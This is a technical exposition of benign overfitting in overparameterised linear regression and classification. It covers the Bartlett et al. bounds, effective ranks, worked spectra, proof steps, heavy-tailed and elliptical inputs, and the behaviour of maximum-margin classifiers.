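Theorem 4 of Bartlett and colleagues (Theorem 1 in the journal version) has two cases, with further constants c and c₁ that also depend only on σₓ. If k* ≥ n/c₁, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c, so overfitting is not benign. If k* < n/c₁, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

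excess risk ≤ c‖β‖²λ₁ max{√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(log(1/δ)/n)} + c log(1/δ) σ_y² (k*/n + n/R*),

and the expected excess risk is at least

(σ²/c)(k*/n + n/R*).

The failure probability δ can be as small as e^(−n/c). The first term of the upper bound controls the bias and the second controls the variance, which is therefore of order k*/n + n/R*.

The term k*/n is the usual variance of least squares with k* features. The term n/R* is the variance from fitting the label noise with the remaining, weaker directions. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, explains the split by writing XXᵀ as the sum of contributions from the top k directions and the tail. If the tail contribution were exactly γI, the top k coefficients would be those of a ridge regression with penalty γ. The tail contribution averages SₖI, so the weak directions act as a ridge penalty of about Sₖ on the strong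 ones. The λ* in the exact formulas plays the same role, with the penalty divided by n.

### A worked example

Suppose n = 100 and Σ has ten eigenvalues equal to 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues equal to 0.001. The total variance is 10 across the strong directions and 10 across the weak directions.

For k < 10, the largest remaining eigenvalue is 1, so rₖ = 20 − k, which is far below bn. At k = 10 the largest remaining eigenvalue drops to 0.001 and rₖ jumps to 10/0.001 = 10,000. This exceeds bn if b is at most 100. The cutoff is then k* = 10, and R* = 10²/(10,000 × 0.001²) = 10,000. The variance factor is

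10/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.11.

The strong directions account for 0.10 of this and the weak ones for 0.01. The interpolator fits all 100 noisy labels exactly, yet its variance is only slightly above the usual k/n for regression on the ten strong features.

For this spectrum, Cheng and Montanari's formulas give λ* ≈ 0.109, which is close to Sₖ/n = 0.1, and a variance of 0.098σ². The table shows the same comparison for other sample sizes with the same spectrum.

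| n | k*/n + n/R* | Variance divided by σ², from the λ* formula | Largest b for which k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.098 | 100 |
| 316 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 31.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 0.121 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 0.502 | 1.000 | 2 |
| 9,000 | 0.901 | 8.912 | 1.1 |

Beyond about 316 samples, adding data increases the variance because n is approaching the interpolation threshold at 10,010. The λ* formula diverges at that threshold, but the factor k*/n + n/R* stays near 1 and so does not reproduce the peak.

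The theorem remains correct because of the constant b. Once n exceeds 10,000/b, no k satisfies rₖ ≥ bn, and the theorem gives only the lower bound σ²/c. It therefore describes the interpolator far from the threshold but does not give the height of the peak.

The proof gives no values for b or c, so we can't tell which row of the table is the last one the theorem covers. The bounds are also far apart. If c were 10, then even with σ_y = σ and log(1/δ) = 1, they would allow any variance from 0.011σ² to 1.1σ² at n = 100.

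### How the proof uses the data assumptions

Let G = XXᵀ, and let wᵢ = Xvᵢ/√λᵢ be the vector in ℝⁿ that lists the i-th rescaled principal component of each training input. Expanding in the eigenvectors of Σ gives

G = λ₁w₁w₁ᵀ + λ₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …,

variance = σ²(λ₁² w₁ᵀG⁻²w₁ + λ₂² w₂ᵀG⁻²w₂ + …).

These identities hold for any input distribution with covariance Σ, as long as G is invertible and the noise variance is σ². The n entries of each wᵢ are independent because the samples are. The vectors w₁, w₂, … are independent of one another only because the second assumption makes the principal components independent, so G is a weighted sum of independent rank-one matrices. Gaussian principal components are automatically independent.

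The next difficulty is that wᵢ also appears inside G. Bartlett and colleagues remove its term, writing G = λᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ + G₋ᵢ. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after the addition of a rank-one matrix, then gives

λᵢ² wᵢᵀG⁻²wᵢ = λᵢ² wᵢᵀG₋ᵢ⁻²wᵢ/(1 + λᵢ wᵢᵀG₋ᵢ⁻¹wᵢ)².

Because wᵢ is independent of the matrix G₋ᵢ, the proof can hold G₋ᵢ fixed and still treat wᵢ as a random vector with squared length close to n. This step requires the components to be independent, not just uncorrelated.

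The sub-Gaussian assumption matters most in the step that bounds the eigenvalues of the tail Gₖ, the part of G with i > k. The mean of Gₖ is SₖI, and the proof requires all n of its eigenvalues to lie within constant factors of Sₖ.

First fix a unit vector u in ℝⁿ. The quadratic form uᵀGₖu is the sum of λᵢ(uᵀwᵢ)² over i > k, and its mean is Sₖ. Each uᵀwᵢ is sub-Gaussian, so its square has exponential tails. Bernstein's inequality, which applies to sums of independent variables with exponential tails, bounds the distance of uᵀGₖu from Sₖ by a constant times

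max{λₖ₊₁t, √(tQₖ)},

except with probability 2e^(−t).

A covering argument extends this bound to every u at once. There is a set of at most 9ⁿ unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within distance 1/4 of one of them. Replacing t by t + n ln 9 makes the bound hold at all these points simultaneously. The error over all unit vectors is then at most 16/9 times the largest error over the set. After some simplification, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−n/c),

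Sₖ/c − cnλₖ₊₁ ≤ every eigenvalue of Gₖ ≤ c(Sₖ + nλₖ₊₁).

If rₖ ≥ bn, then nλₖ₊₁ is at most Sₖ/b. For b larger than c², the lower bound is a positive multiple of Sₖ and all the eigenvalues agree up to a constant factor. The definition of k* comes from the requirement that rₖ ≥ bn. *Deep learning* also gives a converse, which shows that the cutoff reflects a real change in the tail of the data: if the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Gₖ stays bounded with high probability, then rₖ must be at least a constant times n.

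It remains to add up the terms of the variance. For a strong direction, i ≤ k*, dropping the 1 from the denominator cancels λᵢ and leaves at most

wᵢᵀG₋ᵢ⁻²wᵢ/(wᵢᵀG₋ᵢ⁻¹wᵢ)².

This would equal 1/‖wᵢ‖², or about 1/n, if G₋ᵢ were a multiple of the identity. G₋ᵢ can have up to k* eigenvalues much larger than the rest. However, wᵢ is independent of their eigenvectors and k* is small compared with n, so a constant fraction of wᵢ's squared length lies outside their span. Each strong direction therefore contributes at most a constant times 1/n, however large its eigenvalue, and together they contribute order k*/n.

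For a weak direction, i > k*, the proof uses only that every eigenvalue of G is at least a constant times Sₖ. The term is then at most a constant times λᵢ²‖wᵢ‖²/Sₖ². Since ‖wᵢ‖² is about n, the sum over weak directions is of order nQₖ/Sₖ² = n/R*.

The lower bound starts from the same identity for each term but uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in place of the upper estimates. In infinite dimension there are infinitely many terms, so Bartlett and colleagues can't add up their failure probabilities. They instead use a fact about non-negative random variables. If each one exceeds its own threshold with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum exceeds half the sum of the thresholds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, even if the variables are dependent.

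Assuming Gaussian inputs would fix σₓ at 1 and make b and c universal constants, but this proof would still leave their values unspecified. The exact curve is lost because the proof uses covering arguments and inequalities with unstated constants, not because the data are sub-Gaussian.

### Why second moments are not enough

The covariance determines the mean of Gₖ but not its eigenvalues. In the worked example, suppose each of the 10,000 rescaled weak components is 100 with probability 1/20,000, −100 with the same probability, and zero otherwise. The components are still independent with variance 1, so Σ is unchanged. But an input's weak components are now all zero with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

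About 37 of the 100 training inputs then lie in the ten-dimensional space of strong directions. Ten features generally cannot fit 37 noisy labels, so no interpolator exists. The proof fails because Gₖ has about 37 zero eigenvalues. The new components are still sub-Gaussian, but their scale σₓ grows with the number of weak directions, and b and c grow with it.

A fixed bound on the fourth moment would exclude this example, whose kurtosis is 10,000, but it would not make the covering argument work. For a single vector u, Chebyshev's inequality would bound the probability of a large error by a constant times 1/Rₖ. A union bound over 9ⁿ vectors would then require Rₖ to be of order 9ⁿ, which is about 10⁹⁵ when n = 100. With sub-Gaussian tails, the failure probability for each vector shrinks exponentially with n, fast enough to offset the number of vectors.

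Other arguments rely on weaker assumptions. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, replace independence with a small-ball condition. For stochastic gradient descent, fourth-moment assumptions can suffice for risk bounds because the algorithm never inverts G.

### The bias and its Gaussian lower bound

The bias term in Theorem 4 has a much shorter proof. The projection Π removes every training input, so ΠΣ̂Π = 0 and

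bias = βᵀΠ(Σ − Σ̂)Πβ ≤ ‖β‖²‖Σ − Σ̂‖,

where the last norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue. Bartlett and colleagues then apply a bound by Koltchinskii and Lounici on the error of a sample covariance matrix. This step uses sub-Gaussian tails but doesn't need independent components.

This bound can be very loose. In the worked example r₀ = 20, so √(r₀/n) is about 0.45, and the bias bound is at least 0.45‖β‖² even if c = 1. If β lies in the ten strong directions, the λ* formula gives a bias of 0.011‖β‖². A sharper bound, which *Deep learning* credits to Tsigler and Bartlett, is a constant times (Sₖ/n)²‖β‖². Here (Sₖ/n)²‖β‖² = 0.01‖β‖², so the sharper bound has the right order.

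Theorem 4 also contains a lower bound involving the bias, but Bartlett and colleagues prove it only for Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise. For any length ‖β‖, if the noise variance is ‖β‖²λ₁ and r₀ is at least a constant times n log(1 + r₀), some β of that length has excess risk at least a constant times ‖β‖²λ₁ with probability at least 1/4. The lower bound does not constrain the bias when r₀ is below this threshold. The upper bound vanishes only if r₀/n tends to zero, so the two conditions on r₀ leave a gap of a logarithmic factor.

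Its proof is a counting argument that groups the eigenvectors into blocks, each with total variance at least λ₁, and gives β the same coefficient throughout each block. The number of blocks is at least of order n log n, so there are more clearly different choices of β than possible values of the n labels when rounded to finite precision.

The rounding is justified because the noise is Gaussian, and rounding a Gaussian label and then adding a small uniform error barely changes its distribution. The proof uses the Gaussian assumption on the inputs only to bound the probability that ‖x‖ is large, and inputs with independent sub-Gaussian components satisfy a similar bound. This part of the theorem therefore seems to extend to such inputs, provided the noise stays Gaussian.

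### Which spectra are benign

Bartlett and colleagues turn the theorem into a condition on the spectrum alone. They scale Σ so that λ₁ = 1 and call a sequence of covariances benign if r₀/n, k*/n and n/R* all tend to zero as n grows. With ‖β‖ and the noise scale fixed, these conditions are sufficient for the excess risk to vanish. The conditions on k* and R* are also necessary. The condition on r₀ is necessary only up to the logarithmic factor above, and only for the Gaussian problems in that lower bound.

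A large R* requires slowly decaying eigenvalues, which conflicts with the small total variance needed to keep the bias small. Theorem 6 and its expanded version in the appendix show which common spectra satisfy both conditions. The table lists the results, up to the scaling of λ₁.

| Eigenvalues | Benign exactly when |
|---|---|
| i^(−α) (ln(i + 1))^(−s), infinite dimension | α = 1 and s > 1 |
| i^(−1−αₙ), infinite dimension | αₙ → 0 and nαₙ → ∞ |
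| i^(−α) for i ≤ pₙ, zero afterwards, with 0 < α < 1 | pₙ/n → ∞ and pₙ/n^(1/(1−α)) → 0 |
| 1/i for i ≤ pₙ, zero afterwards | (ln pₙ)/√n → ∞ and (ln pₙ)/n → 0 |
| An exponentially decaying sequence plus εₙ for i ≤ pₙ, zero afterwards | pₙ/n → ∞, εₙpₙ/n → 0 and ln(n/(εₙpₙ))/n → 0 |

A fixed infinite-dimensional covariance with power-law decay is benign only at α = 1, as in Cheng and Montanari's calculation, and effective ranks explain why. If α > 1, rₖ grows only in proportion to k, so it reaches bn when k is proportional to n, and k*/n doesn't vanish. At α = 1, with the logarithmic factor, rₖ grows like k log k, so k*/n shrinks like 1/log n. If α < 1, the eigenvalues have an infinite sum, so the covariance isn't admissible.

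Interpolation can be benign under much broader conditions when the dimension is large but finite. With eigenvalues i^(−α) for 0 < α < 1, it is benign when the number of features is well above n and well below n^(1/(1−α)), which is n² for α = 1/2. As α approaches zero, the upper limit falls to n and no allowed range remains, which is consistent with the fact that interpolation with identity covariance (α = 0) is never benign.

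The last row describes inputs whose variance is concentrated in a few directions, with a small amount of isotropic noise added to every feature. Without that noise, the eigenvalues decay too fast for benign overfitting. Adding it gives the interpolator many equally weak directions in which to fit the label noise, and k* is only of order log(n/(εₙpₙ)). The total added variance, εₙpₙ, must be small compared with n, but not exponentially small. The worked example similarly gives a benign sequence if the number of weak directions grows faster than n while their total variance stays at 10.

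Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is unusual in infinite dimension and much more typical in a high but finite dimension where the tail of the covariance eigenvalues is flat or decays slowly. Hastie and colleagues could not have made this comparison using their proportional asymptotics.

### Data without independent components

The independence assumption excludes many natural feature maps. For example, if t is a uniformly random angle, features that are multiples of cos(jt) and sin(jt) for j = 1, 2, … are uncorrelated, but t determines all of them. Bartlett and colleagues point out that their assumption rules out infinite-dimensional kernel methods with continuous kernels on finite-dimensional spaces. The assumption also fails for the neural tangent kernel, a linear approximation to very wide neural networks, so the theorem does not apply directly to the networks that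 motivated it.

The proof uses independence to control the eigenvalues of Gₖ and to separate each wᵢ from the rest of G. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) assumes the eigenvalue control directly, on the view that it can hold without independence.

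## Regression with dependent coordinates or heavy tails

The risk bounds for Gaussian inputs also hold for many inputs with dependent coordinates or heavy tails, but the exact risk curve can differ between input distributions with the same covariance.

### A well-conditioned tail in place of independence

Bartlett and colleagues used independence to show that the eigenvalues of Gₖ, the Gram matrix of the training inputs without their top k principal components, agree up to a constant factor. Tsigler and Bartlett assume this directly, requiring that for some k below n/c, the condition number of Gₖ (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest) be at most L with probability at least 1 − δ. The whitened input must still be a sub-Gaussian vector, but its coordinates may be dependent.

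The earlier proof removed one component at a time from the Gram matrix and relied on that component being independent of the rest. Tsigler and Bartlett split off all k strong directions at once. Let X₁ be the part of the data matrix in those directions and β̂₁ the corresponding part of the interpolator. Whenever Gₖ is invertible,

β̂₁ + X₁ᵀGₖ⁻¹X₁β̂₁ = X₁ᵀGₖ⁻¹y.

If Gₖ were γI, this would be the ridge regression described earlier. A bounded condition number makes Gₖ comparable to SₖI, so the problem reduces to a regression with far more samples than features. The rest of the proof requires the k × k sample covariance of the whitened strong features to be close to the identity, and a few sums over the samples to be close to their means. Both follow from the independence of the samples, however the coordinates depend on each other.

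Write β₁ and β₂ for the parts of β in the strong and weak directions, and Σ₁ for the covariance of the strong features. If the assumed k exceeds k*, the proof replaces it with k*. With probability at least 1 − δ − ce^(−n/c),

- variance ≤ cσ²(k/n + n/Rₖ),
- bias ≤ c(β₂ᵀΣβ₂ + (Sₖ/n)² β₁ᵀΣ₁⁻¹β₁).

The variance bound has the same form as for independent components. In the bias bound, the interpolator loses the weak part of the signal and shrinks the strong part as ridge regression with penalty Sₖ would.

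The matching lower bounds need stronger assumptions. For the variance, Tsigler and Bartlett still require the entries of X to be independent. For the bias, they require that permuting the whitened coordinates does not change their distribution, and they average over random signs for the coefficients of β. With dependent coordinates, the theorem can therefore show that overfitting is benign but not that it is harmful.

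The noise must also be independent of the inputs. Tsigler and Bartlett point to an example by Shamir in which the noise depends on the inputs and the bounds fail, even though the condition number stays bounded. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution in Binary Classification* (2025) bases its analysis of classifiers on the same condition-number assumption.

### When the condition number stays bounded

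A sub-Gaussian assumption bounds the largest eigenvalue of Gₖ from above but does not bound the smallest away from zero. Tsigler and Bartlett show this by multiplying each sub-Gaussian input by √2 or by zero, with probability 1/2 each. The covariance does not change and the inputs remain sub-Gaussian, but the Gram matrix is singular unless every multiplier is √2, which happens with probability 2^(−n).

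The diagonal entries of Gₖ are the squared lengths of the inputs' weak parts, and they lie between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Gₖ. A bounded condition number therefore requires all n lengths to be comparable. Tsigler and Bartlett prove that, for sub-Gaussian inputs, this is nearly sufficient. If rₖ ≥ L²n, and the squared length of an input's weak part is at least c/L times its mean with probability at least (1 − δ)^(1/n), then the condition number is at most L with probability at least 1 − δ − ce^(−n/c). Since (1 − δ)^(1/n) is about 1 − δ/n, inputs with short weak parts must be rare enough that a sample of n probably contains none. The necessary conditions have the same form with different constants.

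Tsigler and Bartlett also bound the condition number for heavy-tailed inputs, using a theorem of Guédon and colleagues. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the length of the weak part is within a constant factor of some value M. Suppose also that, for some h > 4 and some scale s, every one-dimensional projection of the weak part exceeds st in absolute value with probability at most t^(−h). If the ratio (M/s)², which replaces rₖ here, is large compared with n, the condition number is bounded except with probability at most cn^(1−h/4) + nδ. With h = 5, halving the first term takes 16 times as many samples, whereas for sub-Gaussian inputs the corresponding term shrinks exponentially in n.

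The trigonometric features mentioned earlier show how much dependence between coordinates can increase the p needed for a well-conditioned Gram matrix. With independent sub-Gaussian coordinates, p only has to be a large multiple of n. The trigonometric features, scaled as √2 cos(jt) and √2 sin(jt) for j = 1, …, p/2, also have identity covariance, and every input has length exactly √p. But two angles give nearly the same features when they are far less than 1/p apart, and the closest two of n random angles are typically about 1/n² apart. So when p is far below n², two training inputs are nearly identical and the Gram matrix is nearly singular.

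The heavy-tailed theorem applies when p is above n². Every projection on a unit vector is at most √p and has variance 1, so s can be p^(1/2 − 1/h) and the effective rank is at least p^(2/h). This rank is much larger than n when p is much larger than n^(h/2). Since h can be any number above 4, the theorem covers almost the whole range in which the Gram matrix is well conditioned.

This theorem bounds eigenvalues, but the risk bounds above still assume sub-Gaussian inputs. Tsigler and Bartlett argue that most of the proof of those risk bounds needs only the law of large numbers and the convergence of a k-dimensional sample covariance, both of which hold under weak moment assumptions. The step that replaces k by k* would need further work, because it uses sub-Gaussian tails to bound the largest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix at k*.

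### Small-ball conditions

As in the exact formulas, small eigenvalues of the Gram matrix make the variance large, and heavy upper tails do not cause small eigenvalues. *Benign overfitting without concentration* tries to use this fact to avoid assuming light tails. The noise changes the coefficients by at most ‖ε‖/s, where s is the smallest nonzero singular value of X, so a lower bound on s limits the effect of the noise.

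The paper obtains its lower bound from a small-ball condition, which limits the probability that a projection of the whitened input falls close to any given point. For every subspace F of dimension k < p, every point a and every κ > 0, the condition is

P(‖P_F z − a‖ ≤ κ√k) ≤ (Bκ)^k,

where P_F is the projection onto F and B is a constant. If the coordinates are independent and have bounded densities, the condition holds however heavy their tails are. Random signs fail it for small κ, because each coordinate equals 1 with probability 1/2.

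With identity covariance, the condition gives the right variance in a few lines. Recall that the variance is σ² times the sum of 1/dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance from the i-th input to the span of the others. This distance is the length of a projection onto a subspace of dimension k = p − n + 1, and the input is independent of that subspace. The small-ball condition with a = 0 therefore gives P(dᵢ ≤ κ√k) ≤ (Bκ)^k. Integrating this probability over κ gives E[1/dᵢ²] ≤ B²/(k − 2), and so

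expected variance ≤ B²σ² n/(p − n − 1)

for p ≥ n + 2. This is the Gaussian formula multiplied by B². The argument needs neither independent coordinates nor any moment beyond the second.

The theorem in *Benign overfitting without concentration* is intended for general covariances. It assumes the small-ball condition, sub-Gaussian noise and a mild restriction on the diagonal of Σ, and it bounds both the coefficient error and the prediction error. The prediction bound still depends on the inputs' upper tails, through a complexity measure built from their higher moments. The paper calls this measure non-trivial to estimate unless the inputs are sub-Gaussian, and its only worked example is sub-Gaussian.

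The theorem also has a more basic problem. Its proof depends on a positive lower bound on ‖Xt‖ for every unit vector t in ℝᵖ, but when p > n some unit vectors have Xt = 0. As a result, the theorem's main condition requires 0.53p < n/3 + ln p, which is impossible when p > n and p ≥ 13. The relevant quantity is ‖Xᵀu‖ for unit vectors u in ℝⁿ. A discussion at the end of the paper bounds this quantity, but only for Gaussian inputs and an r₀ larger than a constant times n.

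### Independent coordinates with fewer moments

Lecué and Shang (2022), in *A geometrical viewpoint on the benign overfitting property*, develop that last idea into a theorem for heavy-tailed inputs. Their main tool is the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem from convex geometry. For an ellipsoid, it shows that a random n-dimensional slice is nearly a ball if n is below a critical dimension. With Gaussian inputs, this means that all the eigenvalues of Gₖ lie between 1/2 and 3/2 times a common value. For the ellipsoid defined by the weak directions, the critical dimension equals the effective rank rₖ up to a constant factor, which gives the effective rank a geometric meaning.

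Lecué and Shang prove a version of the Dvoretzky–Milman theorem for heavy-tailed vectors and use it to bound the risk. They assume that

- x = Σ^(1/2) z, where z has a symmetric distribution and independent coordinates;
- for every q from 2 to R log n, the q-th moment norm of each projection, (E|xᵀv|^q)^(1/q), is at most Cq^(1/α) times its standard deviation, with α ≤ 2;
- the noise is independent across samples and has a bounded moment of some order r > 4.

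When α = 2, moments can grow as fast as those of a sub-Gaussian variable, and smaller α allows faster growth. If k* is at most a small multiple of n, the excess risk satisfies the same bound as for Gaussian inputs, up to a constant. That bound has the four terms in Tsigler and Bartlett's bounds, evaluated at k*.

The number of required moments grows only logarithmically with n, but it does grow, so for a fixed R the theorem excludes Student t coordinates with 5 degrees of freedom once n is large. Tsigler and Bartlett's eigenvalue bound allows such tails. Lecué and Shang still need independent coordinates.

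Allowing heavy tails mainly lowers the probability with which the risk bound is guaranteed to hold. In the Gaussian theorem, the bound fails with probability at most c₀ exp(−c₁k*), but the heavy-tailed limit on the failure probability includes the terms 1/k* and (c₂/k*)^(r/4). In the earlier example with ten strong directions, k* = 10, so the guaranteed probability is at most 90%. If the number of strong directions stays fixed across a sequence of problems, this probability doesn't approach 1, even if the risk bound goes to zero.

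Lecué and Shang also point out that, under Gaussian noise, no estimator can have vanishing error with failure probability e^(−cn), because the squared error at failure probability δ is at least of order σ² log(1/δ)/n. Tsigler and Bartlett's exponentially small failure probability is consistent with this because it concerns the draw of the inputs, and their variance term is already averaged over the noise.

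For Gaussian inputs, Lecué and Shang also improve the lower bound by proving it for the expected risk at every fixed β, without averaging over random signs. Whether overfitting is benign then depends on Σ and β together, because a signal concentrated in low-variance directions can keep the risk high even if the spectrum of Σ is favourable.

Simulations suggest that, with independent coordinates, Gaussian predictions hold under weaker moment conditions than these theorems require. One set of simulations fits ridge regression over a range of penalties, using n = 300 samples with inputs x = Σ^(1/2) z. The coordinates of z follow one of eight distributions, rescaled to mean zero and variance one: Gaussian, uniform, Laplace, random sign, Poisson, Student t with 5 degrees of freedom, Weibull with shape 0.5, or log-normal. The signal is 1.5 times the first feature, and the noise has variance 0.5.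 The simulations compare the test error with an upper bound, derived for Gaussian inputs, that combines the training error with the norm of the fitted coefficients.

| p | Eigenvalues of Σ | Minimum-norm interpolator | Gaussian bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | All 1 | Worse than predicting zero | Close to the test error |
| 3,000 | Three equal to 1, the rest 0.0025 | Nearly optimal | Close at every penalty |
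| 3,000 | Three equal to 1, then 1/k² | Far from optimal | Close until the test error starts to rise, then much too high |

The choice of distribution hardly affects the shape of the error curves, although heavy tails make the results more variable. The same holds when the label includes a nonlinear term and noise whose size depends on the input. The bound becomes too high in the last row for Gaussian inputs as well, so heavy tails are not the cause.

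The exact formulas agree with the first two rows. For p = 350, the Gaussian excess risk is 0.32 + 3.06 = 3.38, while predicting zero gives 2.25. For the second design, the λ* formulas give an excess risk of about 0.06, which is small compared with the noise variance of 0.5.

### Elliptical data

All eight distributions in those simulations have independent coordinates. Elliptical data have the form x = √τ g, where g is a Gaussian vector with covariance Σ and τ > 0 is an independent random factor with mean 1. The covariance of x is still Σ, but the shared factor makes all the coordinates large or small together.

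The minimum-norm interpolator on such data reduces exactly to the Gaussian case. A coefficient vector b fits the i-th sample if √τᵢ gᵢᵀb = √τᵢ gᵢᵀβ + εᵢ. Dividing by √τᵢ gives

gᵢᵀb = gᵢᵀβ + εᵢ/√τᵢ.

The same vectors b satisfy both equations, so the equations have the same shortest solution. Interpolating elliptical data is therefore equivalent to interpolating Gaussian data with noise εᵢ/√τᵢ, whose average variance is σ²E[1/τ].

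The training inputs span the same space as the Gaussian vectors gᵢ, so the bias does not change. The variance is a sum over samples of the noise variance σ²/τᵢ times a weight that depends only on the Gaussian vectors. All the weights have the same mean, so for every Σ with an invertible Gram matrix, the expected variance is E[1/τ] times the Gaussian value. With identity covariance and p ≥ n + 2, this gives

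expected excess risk = ‖β‖²(1 − n/p) + σ² n E[1/τ]/(p − n − 1).

Since the mean of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the mean, E[1/τ] is at least 1, with equality only if τ is constant. Random lengths can therefore only increase the expected risk of interpolation. If E[1/τ] is finite and does not depend on n, expected bias and variance vanish for exactly the same sequences of Σ and β as with Gaussian inputs, and at the same rates, but with a different constant in the variance.

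The multivariate t distribution with ν > 2 degrees of freedom has τ = (ν − 2)/W, where W is a chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom. This gives E[τ] = 1 and E[1/τ] = ν/(ν − 2), which is 5/3 for ν = 5. The coordinates have the same marginal distributions and covariance as the Student t coordinates in the simulations. But with n = 300, p = 350 and the same signal and noise, the expected excess risk is 0.32 + 5.10 = 5.42 instead of 3.38. Only the dependence between coordinates differs, so universality in the sense of an identical risk curve fails for elliptical data.

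Below the threshold, the shortcut no longer works, because least squares leaves training errors and dividing a sample by √τᵢ changes its weight. A leave-one-out argument gives the limiting curve for identity covariance. Let v be the limit of the variance divided by σ². The leverage of a sample, meaning the effect of its label on its own fitted value, is close to τᵢv/(1 + τᵢv). The leverages of all n samples add up to p, so v solves

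E[τv/(1 + τv)] = p/n.

If τ = 1, this gives the Gaussian limit (p/n)/(1 − p/n). The table compares limiting variances for Gaussian inputs and for the multivariate t with 5 degrees of freedom.

| p/n | Gaussian variance/σ² | Multivariate t variance/σ² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.123 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 14.4 | 1.60 |
| 1.1 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
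| 10 | 0.111 | 0.185 | 1.67 |

With many samples per feature, the length factors average out and the Gaussian formula is nearly right. The ratio rises to 5/3 at the threshold and stays there as the number of features increases further.

The factor E[1/τ] depends mainly on how often inputs are unusually short. With 3 degrees of freedom, the multivariate t has an infinite fourth moment, yet its variance is only three times the Gaussian value. By contrast, if τ is uniform between 0 and 2, the input is sub-Gaussian but E[1/τ] is infinite, so the expected risk is infinite at every p > n. For a typical training set, the variance then exceeds the Gaussian value by a factor that grows like (ln n)/2. A short input is harmful because its label contains as much noise as any other but the interpolator needs large coefficients to fit it. (The fourth-moment condition used for stochastic gradient descent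 depends instead on E[τ²], and so on unusually long inputs.)

Elliptical data also show that benign overfitting does not require a bounded condition number. For the multivariate t with 5 degrees of freedom and large p, the squared length of the longest input is typically about 27 times that of the shortest among 100 inputs, and about 300 times among 10,000. The condition number is at least as large as this ratio, so it grows without bound as the number of inputs increases, but the expected variance remains exactly 5/3 of the Gaussian value. The small-ball condition is also too strict here, because every projection of an input is short when τ is small, so the constant B would have to grow with p.

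The statistician Noureddine El Karoui has long warned that the covariance alone does not determine how high-dimensional regression behaves. In models with independent components, the inputs have nearly equal lengths and are nearly orthogonal after whitening, but real data may not have this geometry. Elliptical models keep the near-orthogonality but let the lengths vary.

Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues (2023) derive exact asymptotics for elliptical inputs, including some with infinite variance, in *High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data*. For ridge regression, they find that the excess risk decays at the same rate for all input distributions in their family with a finite second moment, and can decay faster when the second moment is infinite. As with interpolation, the rate is universal over a much larger class of inputs than the risk curve is.

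## Classifiers trained on sub-Gaussian and strongly log-concave clusters

Benign overfitting also occurs in classification, where the label is +1 or −1 and the model predicts it from the sign of a score. Theorems for linear classifiers rely on sub-Gaussian assumptions much like those for regression. An early theorem for neural networks also assumed strong log-concavity, because a network's score is not a linear function of the input.

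### Two clusters with flipped labels

In the usual model, a fair coin decides the clean label ỹ, and the input is

x = ỹμ + z,

where μ is a fixed vector and z is independent noise with mean zero. The inputs therefore form two clusters, centred at μ and −μ. The observed label y differs from ỹ with probability η. If the flips are random, no classifier can have a test error below η. Overfitting is benign when a classifier fits every training label, including the flipped ones, and its test error is still close to η.

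Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, explain how this is possible with a very simple linear classifier, the sum of the training inputs multiplied by their labels. With n₊ clean labels and n₋ flipped ones, the sum is

w = (n₊ − n₋)μ + Σ yᵢzᵢ.

Suppose 5 of n = 100 labels are flipped, ‖μ‖² = 100, and z is a standard Gaussian vector in p = 50,000 dimensions. For a flipped training example, the first term of w contributes about −90 × 100 = −9,000 to yᵢwᵀxᵢ, which has the wrong sign. But the second term contains yᵢzᵢ, which contributes ‖zᵢ‖², or about 50,000, so w fits the flipped label. For a fresh input, ỹwᵀx has a mean of about 9,000 and a standard deviation of about 2,400, so the classifier gets the clean label wrong on about 1 in 10,000 inputs. w can fit each training label along the direction of that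 input's noise, and fresh inputs have almost no component in that direction.

This classifier would not fit the flipped labels if the dimension p were below 9,000. If p were much larger than 50,000, the standard deviation on fresh inputs, which grows like √(np), would far exceed the mean.

### The maximum-margin linear classifier

Most theorems concern the maximum-margin classifier, which is the shortest vector w with yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example. If some linear classifier fits all the labels, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to w, so the maximum-margin classifier is the counterpart of the minimum-norm interpolator in regression.

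Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, assume that, up to a rotation, z has independent sub-Gaussian coordinates with a common scale, and that E‖z‖² is at least a constant times p. An adversary may choose which labels to flip, as long as the overall probability of a flip is at most a small constant η. The theorem requires, for a large constant C,

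- n ≥ C log(1/δ),
- p ≥ C max{n‖μ‖², n² log(n/δ)},
- ‖μ‖² ≥ C log(n/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-margin classifier then fits every training label and has

test error ≤ η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/p).

The first half of the proof bounds the error of a given w. The classifier makes a mistake on a clean label when ỹwᵀz is below −wᵀμ. Since wᵀz is a weighted sum of independent sub-Gaussian variables, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−c(wᵀμ)²/‖w‖²). The proof uses the tails of a fresh input only in this step, and only in the direction of w.

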